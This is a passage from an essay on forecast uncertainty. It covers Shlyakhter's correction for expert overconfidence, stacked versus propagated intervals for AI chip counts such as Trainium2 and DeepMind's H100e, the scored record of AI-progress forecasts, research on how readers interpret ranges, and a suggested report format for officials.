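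He then divided each change by the old measurement's standard error. In 1961, for example, physicists gave the electron's mass as 0.510976 in their usual units, with a standard error of 0.000007. The 1990 value was 0.510999, 3.3 standard errors higher.

On a bell curve, 5% of the changes would exceed two standard errors, but between 15% and 30% did. About 5% exceeded four standard errors, roughly 700 times as many as a bell curve predicts. The same pattern appeared in about 200 pairs of uranium measurements on soil from a former weapons plant in Ohio, where lawyers had asked for repeat measurements.

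Forecasts did worse. The United Nations published high, medium and low projections of the 1985 population for 164 countries. Shlyakhter treated the range from low to high as a 68% interval, so half the range was one standard deviation. He used only the 114 countries whose projections missed by fewer than ten standard deviations. He also examined official US energy projections for 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections had smaller errors but also narrower ranges, so they missed by about as many standard deviations as the earlier ones. Projections for whole sectors of the economy were no more reliable than projections for their parts.

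### A correction with one parameter

Shlyakhter's explanation is that experts estimate the middle without bias but understate the standard deviation by an unknown factor. In his model, this factor is at least 1, and its excess over 1 follows the upper half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of u. If u is 0, the experts are right about their uncertainty. For u of at least 1 and deviations of at least three stated standard deviations, he gives a shortcut:

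chance of a deviation larger than x ≈ exp(−x ÷ (0.7u + 0.6))

A u of about 1 fitted the measurements, and a u of about 3 fitted the population and energy forecasts. With u = 3, the denominator is 2.7, and the chance falls to 5% at x = 2.7 × ln(20), or 8.1. A bell curve reaches 5% at 1.96, so a 95% interval for a forecast has to be about four times as wide as the stated one. The full model gives these corrections:

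| Kind of estimate | u | Stated 90% intervals that contain the truth | Widening needed for a real 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overconfidence | 0 | 90% | none |
| Measurements | 1 | 67% | 1.9 times |
| Population and energy forecasts | 3 | 45% | 3.8 times |

For lognormal quantities, the widening applies to the logarithm. If a forecast could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, widening its interval 3.8 times raises that factor to 1.5^3.8, or about 4.7.

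The factor for forecasts is less certain than the one for measurements. Nobody had said that the population and energy ranges were 68% intervals. Shlyakhter notes that the forecasters would look even more overconfident if the ranges were meant to cover a higher percentage, but they would look better if the intended percentage was lower. All the energy projections were for the same year, so one surprise, such as an unexpected oil price, could explain many of the misses. On the other hand, he left out errors of ten or more standard deviations, which makes the record look better than it was.

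### When stacking hides overconfidence

Shlyakhter tried the correction on the cancer risk to children who swallow soil containing benzene. The risk is a product of the benzene concentration, the amount of soil swallowed and the potency of benzene, divided by body weight. The first three inputs are lognormal, with log spreads of 0.77, 0.80 and 0.67, and body weight varies much less. His inputs give these results:

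| Calculation | Lifetime cancer risk, per billion |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile, spreads as stated | 1.4 |
| 95th percentile, corrected with u = 1 | 9 |
| 95th percentile, corrected with u = 3 | about 500 |
| Stack of all four inputs at their cautious 5% ends | 9 |

The risk figure from multiplying the upper limits matches the distribution corrected for the overconfidence typical of physical measurements. Shlyakhter called the match "coincidental" and warned that multiplying upper limits may not be cautious enough in other cases. If the inputs were as overconfident as the population and energy forecasts, the true risk would have about a one in six chance of exceeding that figure.

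Stacking n equally uncertain inputs makes the interval √n times as wide on the logarithmic scale. That factor happens to equal the correction for measurements when there are three or four inputs, and the correction for forecasts when there are about 14. But the number of inputs is unrelated to how overconfident their suppliers were.

The same coincidence occurs in the DeepMind estimate. Making its interval 1.9 times as wide gives 0.66 to 3.8 million H100e, close to the stacked range of 0.64 to 3.9 million. For the B200 price, which has only two inputs, stacking makes the interval just 1.4 times as wide.

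### Intervals built from past errors

When a forecaster has a long record, its past errors can be used to set the interval. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, using 18 quantities from the US government's *Annual Energy Outlook*, such as electricity sales and the price of natural gas. The outlook gives a central projection and several scenarios but no probabilities.

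Kaack and colleagues calculated the errors of past projections separately for each number of years ahead. They then put a bell curve around each new projection, using the standard deviation of the past errors as its standard deviation. For prices, they used errors in the logarithm of the price. They built the curves from data for 1985 to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014, scoring each distribution on how narrow it was and how close it was to the outcome. The bell curves scored better than the published scenarios for all 18 quantities.

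The size of past errors was a useful guide to future errors, but correcting new projections for the direction of those errors mostly didn't help. If earlier projections had been too high, lowering the new ones by the typical error made most of them less accurate. For 10 of the 18 quantities, assuming no change from the last known value was more accurate than the official projection.

About 30 years of forecasts is a small sample, as Kaack and colleagues acknowledge, and changes in technology, regulation and the government's own models make old errors less relevant. A bell curve may also understate the chance of extreme errors, which are common in energy forecasting. With so little data, an interval for five years ahead can by chance be narrower than one for four years ahead. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) averages the two widths whenever the interval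 for the later date would be narrower.

Not all forecasters are overconfident, so widening every interval fourfold would be a mistake. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) found that 80% intervals built from past errors contained close to 80% of outcomes for Germany. The professional forecasters' own intervals for US inflation were too wide, about 75% longer than the ones built from past errors.

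### Chip counts and company disclosures

AI estimates have a much shorter track record. In the clearest miss, Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, with a "plausible range" of 2 to 3 million. A month later, Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

If the range was a 90% interval of a lognormal, the truth was 4.5 standard deviations from the median. A miss that large would have a chance of about 1 in 180,000 on a bell curve, but 19% on Shlyakhter's curve for forecasts. If "plausible" meant only a two-in-three chance, the truth was still 2.7 standard deviations from the median. Widening the range by the factor for measurements gives 1.7 to 3.6 million, which still excludes the true value. Widening it by the factor for forecasts gives 1.1 to 5.3 million, which includes it. This one miss shows that the range was too narrow, but it can't show which factor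 is right.

The estimate had started from two data-centre sites in Amazon's Project Rainier, built for the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI has since set out that reasoning as a model, which adds the chips at the two sites and divides by two shares:

| Input | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, Indiana | 500,000–1,000,000 |
| Trainium2 chips at Madison, Mississippi | 190,000–540,000 |
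| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips | 70%–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips | 60%–90% |

Simulation gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Stacking the same inputs gives about 0.9 to 3.7 million:

- Low end: (500,000 + 190,000) ÷ (0.85 × 0.90) ≈ 0.9 million
- High end: (1,000,000 + 540,000) ÷ (0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 3.7 million

Amazon's figure is inside both ranges, at about the 9th percentile of the simulated distribution. Epoch AI wrote up the model after Amazon's disclosure, so this is not a blind test. An analyst who knows the answer can easily choose ranges that include it.

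The disclosure also suggests that either the two sites held a larger share of Amazon's chips than Epoch AI assumed, or they held fewer chips than it estimated. Its central estimates put just over a million chips at the sites, which is 74% of 1.4 million, while the middle of the two share ranges implies 58%. A Morgan Stanley forecast from February 2025 had already pointed to a lower total. It put that year's production of Trainium2 chips at 1.1 million, which Epoch AI now calls "quite consistent" with Amazon's figure.

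The estimates for Nvidia came closer. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million Hopper chips is about 8% above Nvidia's figure, though Epoch AI had fitted its prices to that figure. Its estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell chips is 15% below Nvidia's. Rounding is unlikely to explain the Blackwell gap, since Epoch AI thinks the head of a public company would probably round sales down.

| Estimate | 90% interval | Disclosed | Inside? | Had the analysts seen the answer? |
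|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2, January 2026 | 2M–3M ("plausible") | 1.4M | No | No |
| Trainium2, later model | 1.3M–2.7M | 1.4M | Yes | Yes |
| Hopper, shared price error | 3.7M–4.9M | 4M | Yes | Yes, and adjusted prices |
| Blackwell, shared price error | 2.2M–2.9M | 3M | No | Yes, but left the gap |

Both intervals that contain the disclosed number come from estimates that the analysts made or adjusted after seeing it. The misses went in opposite directions, so the record gives no reason to move future counts up or down, but it does suggest that the intervals should be wider.

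### Scored forecasts of AI progress

Many recent forecasts about AI now have outcomes, but most published scores compare only the median with the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, who forecast the end of 2025 about a year ahead:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
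| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

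The revenue error came partly from an input that looked certain. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but that relied on an August figure for OpenAI, and the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, and actual growth was about 4.8-fold. The starting point was too low by a factor of 1.36 and the growth forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4, which together give the 1.9-fold miss. A simulation with a wide range for growth and a fixed starting point would not have accounted for nearly half of the error.

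Probabilities reveal more about width. A forecasting tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
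| MATH benchmark score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are the chances of progress at least that fast, three of the four outcomes were outside the superforecasters' 80% intervals and one was outside their 90% intervals. One outcome was outside the experts' 80% intervals, and none were outside their 90% intervals. All four outcomes were on the fast side.

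The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions with known answers, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

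Todd (2026) scored his own intervals in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Three outcomes fell inside them and two fell outside, both because AI improved much faster than he forecast. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early.

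Todd doesn't say what probability the intervals were meant to cover. Two misses in five is about what to expect from 50% intervals, but with 90% intervals, two or more misses would happen only 8% of the time. Two of the three successes, on revenue and METR's time horizon, are provisional because those forecasts are for the end of 2026.

Todd's explanation matters more than the count. In early 2025, nobody knew whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the slower one, and Todd often forecast a value halfway between them. A mixture of the two trends would have put substantial probability on the one that turned out to be right.

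Forecasts about mathematics were decades too late. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help, by 2040.

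Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A distribution that includes both is therefore about √2, or 1.4, times as wide as a typical expert's own. An analyst who consults only one expert, or averages the ends of everyone's intervals, leaves out the half that comes from disagreement. For LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, the highest quarter of superforecasters' forecasts were 60% or more by 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

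Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on how they average. Grouping predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Some shortfall was to be expected, because the scenario described the most likely year rather than the median. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI experts surveyed in 2016 missed with only one of their 90% intervals, having been too optimistic about when AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

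When recent forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue have missed, they have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. The record of energy forecasts is a reason not to automatically shift every new forecast towards faster progress in response. A forecaster who can name the cause of the misses, as Todd could, should correct it. Otherwise, it is safer to widen the interval in both directions.

### How to widen an interval

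Forecasters can check coverage by recording each interval and its percentage before the answer is known, then counting the misses on each side. Twenty 90% intervals should produce about two misses. Five or more misses would occur only 4% of the time if the intervals were sound, but about 84% of the time if they were as overconfident as the physical measurements. These odds assume independent errors, so twenty forecasts that all depend on the pace of AI progress amount to far fewer than twenty tests.

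Very wide intervals do well on coverage alone, so the analyst should also use a score that penalises width. *EnergyMamba* (2026), a study of energy forecasting, uses the interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. In millions of Trainium2 chips, the January range scores 1 + 20 × 0.6 = 13, the stacked range scores 2.8 and the later model scores 1.4. The later model's score overstates its forecasting skill because its makers knew the answer.

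A forecaster can use past errors to decide how far to widen an interval. Each error is the logarithm of a past estimate divided by the true value. The root of the average squared error, multiplied by 1.645, gives the distance on the log scale from the estimate to each end of a 90% interval. With only a few errors, a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples, replaces 1.645. Epoch AI's two Nvidia errors give a 90% interval of a factor of about 1.5 either way. Adding the January Trainium2 error raises this factor to 2.3.

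The choice of past errors therefore matters a lot. The interval for Google's TPUs in the DeepMind estimate allows for an error of only a factor of about 1.22 in either direction. Google's spending on TPUs is itself an estimate, unlike Nvidia's revenue, so a factor of 1.5 seems like the minimum. The 36% revision to TPU computing capacity also suggests that the interval should be wider.

Shlyakhter recommended applying such a factor only after a standard uncertainty analysis, and stating it clearly so that readers can remove it. He thought experts would often be better placed to include it than decision-makers. Where possible, the analyst should widen the inputs and run the simulation again, because widening the result directly can push it past physical limits. For example, making DeepMind's interval 3.8 times as wide would put its upper end at 9.3 million H100e, although Google owned only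 about 5 million.

**An analyst can add weight for a wrong model**, because past errors may not include the way the current model could fail. Suppose the analyst gives a 20% chance that the DeepMind model has a serious flaw, in which case the log spread would be three times as large. Using the mixture widens the 90% interval from 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e to about 0.8 to 3.1 million.

Mistakes in code and graphs also count as model errors. By early 2026, METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the AI 2027 timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the model's published graph, which contained an error. If the past errors already include failures of this kind, adding the full weight would count them twice.

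When a company publishes the true number, the analyst should replace the estimate and keep the old one on record, as Epoch AI did with its estimate of 2.5 million. The disclosed number may still need an interval. Amazon's figure was for chips "landed", which could mean delivered or in operation, and it described early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggested an error of perhaps 10%. The analyst should then revise other estimates that rely on the same inference, and test the new intervals against the next disclosure before using it to adjust them.

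## How each presentation misleads decision-makers

Even a sound interval can mislead readers who take it to mean something the analyst did not intend. Suppose an official inspects any AI developer with at least a 15% chance of having had more than 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and asks an analyst about Google DeepMind. The stacked range from the earlier calculation, 0.64 to 3.9 million, shows only that a number above 2.5 million is possible. The official has to guess how likely it is, and the guess depends on how they picture the values inside the range:

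| How the official reads the estimate | Chance of more than 2.5 million | Inspect? |
|---|---|---|
| Stack, with the top end as the true figure | 100% | Yes |
| Stack, with every value equally likely | 43% | Yes |
| Stack, as the 90% interval of a bell curve | 41% | Yes |
| Stack, as the 90% interval of a lognormal | 20% | Yes |
| Propagated distribution | 5% | No |

All five rows come from the same six inputs. An official who wants a single forecast may take the middle of the stack, 2.27 million, which is 44% above the median of the propagated distribution.

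### What people see in a range

In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015), lay people differed substantially in how they pictured the likelihood of the values inside a numerical range, whether the range described a probability or an outcome. A simple graph made their answers more alike, and a best estimate led more people to picture something like a bell curve. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most people who saw only a range pictured either a flat distribution or a bell curve, but some pictured a U, with the ends more likely than the middle.

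Other readers take the worst number in a range as the correct one. The same review describes an experiment in which Johnson and Slovic told people that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in 1 person in a million, but that the real figure might be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct. The participants were a convenience sample of Americans, so the exact share may not hold elsewhere. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites one later study that supported the finding and another with mixed results.

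Skill with numbers doesn't reliably prevent these differences. Dieckmann and colleagues found that more numerate people were more likely to picture a bell curve, but *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that highly numerate participants, though more accurate overall, were more prone to picture a nearly flat distribution. So an analyst can't assume that expert readers will picture the intended distribution.

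*Seeing What You Want to See* reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews also affected the distribution they pictured behind an ambiguous range. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence, but it weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear. A stacked range comes without probabilities, so it has no correct interpretation of this kind. Someone who wants DeepMind inspected can cite the report's figure of 3.9 million and DeepMind's defenders can cite its figure of 0.64 million, both accurately.

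### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some analysts leave out the interval because they fear that readers will stop believing the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

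In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

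| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal warning clearly reduced trust in the number, while the small drop with the range was not statistically significant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the small drop is real. This much larger experiment surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found that a numerical range may slightly lower trust in the number but has no effect on trust in its source.

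A range reduced trust more when it came without a central number. In their third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave about 1,200 people different versions of a news article about a fall in UK unemployment. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" to the figure of 116,000 barely changed trust in the number, but giving only the range lowered it by about half a point. Writing the same uncertainty as "±99,000" also lowered trust by about half a point, although it caused no significant drop in a later experiment on migration. It is therefore plausible that including a central number helps, but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment. Calling the figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

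The migration experiment, with about 1,050 people, used a topic that divides the British public. People who disliked immigration trusted the statistics less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else. Worldviews may therefore change how people interpret a range without changing how much the range reduces their trust.

These experiments asked members of the public about official statistics, most of which describe the present or the past. The participants did not have to make any decisions, and an official who has to act on a forecast may react differently.

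### Precision that the inputs don't support

A propagated distribution can lead to the opposite error, because decision-makers may mistake its narrower interval for better knowledge. People feel that narrow ranges convey more knowledge and certainty than wide ones, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. DeepMind's propagated interval is less than half as wide as the stacked range, but the analyst learned nothing new about DeepMind by running the simulation.

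The width of a range may matter mostly to readers who can compare it with another range. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, but each participant saw only one version. The width did not significantly affect how uncertain the number seemed. A reader who sees a single interval may therefore need to be told whether it is wide or narrow for that kind of estimate.

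The 5% in the inspection example is also less solid than it looks. It depends on Epoch AI's guesses about how Google divides its chips, and on choices that earlier sections questioned:

| Change to the DeepMind estimate | Chance of more than 2.5 million |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Bell curves on the log-odds of DeepMind's two shares | 7% |
| A 20% chance of a serious flaw that triples the log spread | 10% |
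| An interval 1.9 times as wide, the correction for past physical measurements | 20% |

The first three rows support the decision not to inspect, but the last reverses it. The decision therefore depends on how overconfident the analysts were, which an official who sees only "5%" can't know. The whole table lets the official ask whether Epoch AI's record justifies the last row.

Readers can also discard the distribution and keep only its median. DeepMind's median of 1.58 million is below the limit, so they may conclude that the limit won't be exceeded. But the median would be below the limit whether the chance of exceeding it was 1% or 49%.

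### How the press read AI 2027

Forecast dates lose their distributions in the same way. *AI 2027* followed its authors' most likely year, not their later medians. When the AI Futures Project published its new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had delayed their predictions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists three mistakes in the coverage:

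- Some articles implied that the forecasters had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
- Some compared the old most likely year with a new median, or with the date that the new model produced when every parameter was at its median.
- Some attributed the dates on the model's website to Daniel Kokotajlo, but the default settings were Eli Lifland's.

The median date and the date from median parameters can differ considerably, because a complicated model need not turn typical inputs into a typical output. Choosing the wrong pair of numbers can more than double the apparent delay:

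| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Scenario's most likely year, then Lifland's median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

The delays count a year without a month as the middle of that year, as the forecasters did in their own graph.

The newspapers were right that the forecasters now expected slower progress, but wrong about the size of the change and about how certain the original forecast had been. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, writing that the comparison was "tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It had also named a scenario after a single year, and few readers will look past a title to find the median forecast. After the articles appeared, the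 project changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

### Caution and the order of priorities

Cautious estimates also distort comparisons between risks, because they exaggerate some more than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrated this with two substances. Substance A is twice as dangerous as B, but regulators overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A, so the regulators control B first when they should start with A.

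Their real example was a US rule to reduce lead in petrol. Critics feared that the rule would increase benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the benzene risk cautiously, by extrapolating from workers whose exposure was more than 1,000 times the normal level. For lead, it counted only harms that researchers had documented at or near current levels. This difference in method made benzene look worse relative to lead, and could have led EPA to rank the two risks in the wrong order. Lead still ranked as the greater risk, because EPA estimated fewer than four cancer cases a year from benzene at service stations, while the lead rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year.

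Comparisons between AI developers can go wrong in the same way. OpenAI has a higher median than DeepMind (1.74 million H100e compared with 1.58 million) but a lower 95th percentile (2.19 million compared with 2.55 million). An official who ranks developers by their 95th percentiles would put DeepMind first, mainly because less is known about it.

In a 1989 reply to the critics of caution, Finkel agreed that uneven caution distorts priorities and called this a better argument than the complaint that all the estimates are too high. But he thought that critics who described a "cascade" of cautious steps had confused probability with magnitude. A product of five cautious inputs is very unlikely to be too low, but if it is, it may be far too low. His example was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level was about 10 picocuries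 per litre, but only about 20% of the homes exceeded it.

Averages this far into the tail do make caution more reasonable, and with an even wider distribution a cautious figure can fall below the mean, though it doesn't in the radon example. If the radon levels were lognormal, a mean at the 80th percentile would imply a σ of about 1.7, and the 95th percentile would still be almost four times the mean. Multiplying five independent inputs with that spread, each at its 95th percentile, would give a result more than 800 times the mean result. Finkel's argument therefore supports using a single cautious input much more strongly than it supports combining several.

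He had stronger evidence that some official figures were less cautious than people assumed. EPA had recently lowered its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of nine. Government researchers then calculated the uncertainty and found that the 95th percentile might be 1.5 times the original estimate. If they were right, an agency that wanted to use the 95th percentile would need a figure more than 13 times the new one.

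A more recent guide by British nuclear operators, Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), warns that stacking cautious assumptions can make a site less safe. Exaggerating the risk of an accident can lead to extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to radiation, or delay the dismantling of a hazardous building. The operators pay for safety measures, so they have an interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible. They still recommend caution when analysing accidents that a plant must withstand, especially where a small change in an input could cause a much worse accident. They want analysts to identify every cautious assumption openly.

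Both sides in the older dispute wanted more than a single cautious number. Nichols and Zeckhauser asked scientists to state how likely each estimate was, so that policymakers could use the mean. If a risk has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10,000, the mean is 1.9 in 100,000. Finkel wanted full descriptions of uncertainty but objected to replacing cautious figures with best estimates, because a best estimate also contains a judgement about which errors are worse. He noted that officials who rely on best estimates will still rank some uncertain risks wrongly, and warned that uncertainty analyses are expensive, hard to explain and open to subtle manipulation.

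Nichols and Zeckhauser did not think a plain range would solve the problem either. For the dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene, analysts tried just two values for each of three factors, and their highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that officials who receive only such a range have to make the scientific judgements themselves.

### Scenarios without probabilities

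Climate researchers argued over whether to provide probabilities. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and treated them all as equally sound. The next year, it combined 35 of them with several climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. This was a stacked range, because the low end combined low emissions with a less sensitive climate and the high end combined high emissions with a more sensitive one.

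In 2001, the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* that policymakers could not decide what to do about dangerous warming without knowing how likely it was, and that if experts gave no probabilities, less informed people would invent their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, refused to assign probabilities. They replied in *Nature* that natural scientists can derive probabilities from repeated measurements, but emissions depend on how societies will choose to develop. They thought probabilities from experts would only disguise that uncertainty.

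In a 2001 paper in *Science*, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the IPCC's emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% interval for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C, about a quarter narrower than the IPCC's range. Their result depended on the equal weights, which nobody could justify from data.

Later events supported Schneider's prediction about readers. The IPCC's 2013 assessment used four new pathways, again without probabilities. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote that the highest, RCP8.5, was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, but that many researchers, policymakers and journalists had treated it as "business as usual", the outcome to expect without new climate policies. RCP8.5 would require coal use to increase about fivefold by the end of the century.

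Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of the pathway. Fifteen years of agreement is a good reason to use RCP8.5 for the near future but weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways differ most in later decades.

Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that no record of past frequencies could supply the missing probabilities. But when probabilities were withheld, many readers settled on the most extreme scenario. A partial solution is to give separate probabilities for each course of action, as Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005) did in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*. An official can then see how much each pathway changes the danger without anyone having to predict which one governments will choose. The AI Futures Project's dates are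 also conditional, since they apply only if nobody deliberately slows development.

Epoch AI forecast the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, giving scenarios without probabilities. It advised that regulators who rely on compute thresholds must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Missing probabilities do little harm when a conclusion holds at both ends of the range, and this one does, because even the conservative scenario has 61 such models by 2030, compared with a few in 2025.

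The gap between the conservative and aggressive scenarios matters for a budget. If reviewing one model takes two staff-years, reviewing every model in the forecast would take 122 staff-years in the conservative scenario and 1,056 in the aggressive one. A legislature that opposes regulation could fund the lower figure, and its opponents could demand the higher one. The report's subtitle gives only the median scenario, "over 200 by 2030", so a hurried reader would miss both the low and high estimates.

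### A report format

A report can prevent most of these errors if it gives readers the probability they need and shows where it came from. For DeepMind, the full record would contain seven parts:

| Part | Content for DeepMind |
|---|---|
| Formula | Owned fleet × operational share × DeepMind's share, in H100e on 31 December 2025 |
| Input table | A median, a 90% interval and the evidence for each of the six inputs, with DeepMind's two shares marked as guesses |
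| Dependence | Correlation of 0.5 between DeepMind's two shares; everything else independent |
| Percentiles | 5th: 1.01 million; 50th: 1.58 million; 95th: 2.55 million |
| Chance of crossing the limit | About 5% above 2.5 million; 7% to 20% with the changes tested |
| Main driver | DeepMind's share of Google's AI computing, which accounts for 63% of the squared width |
| Left out | Research that also serves Google's advertising; errors in the method that no input range covers |

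The analyst should ask the official for the limit before writing the report, because standard percentiles may not answer the official's question. Naming the main driver is more useful if the report also states what value of it would change the decision. Here, learning DeepMind's exact share of Google's AI computing would put the chance of exceeding 2.5 million at 15% or higher only if the share were about 61% or more. The official could therefore ask Google whether the share is more than three-fifths, which Google might answer more readily than a request for the exact figure.

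If the analyst also includes a stacked range, they should state on its label that it has no probability attached and that its middle is not a forecast. A date forecast should always name the statistic, such as "median" or "most likely year", and an update should include the old value of the same statistic.

Few readers will study all seven parts. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, divides audiences into three levels and reserves the most detailed material for technical readers. It also cautions that little research exists on how to help non-scientists make decisions with uncertain information. Words such as "unlikely" need a number beside them. In *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, participants criticised a purely verbal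 scale as open to misinterpretation and suggested printing the probabilities next to the phrases.

A summary for the official could then read: "DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.0 to 2.6 million). It is unlikely to have had more than 2.5 million. The chance is 5% in our model, but it could be as high as 20% if we have been as overconfident as scientists often are. The main uncertainty is how Google divides its chips."
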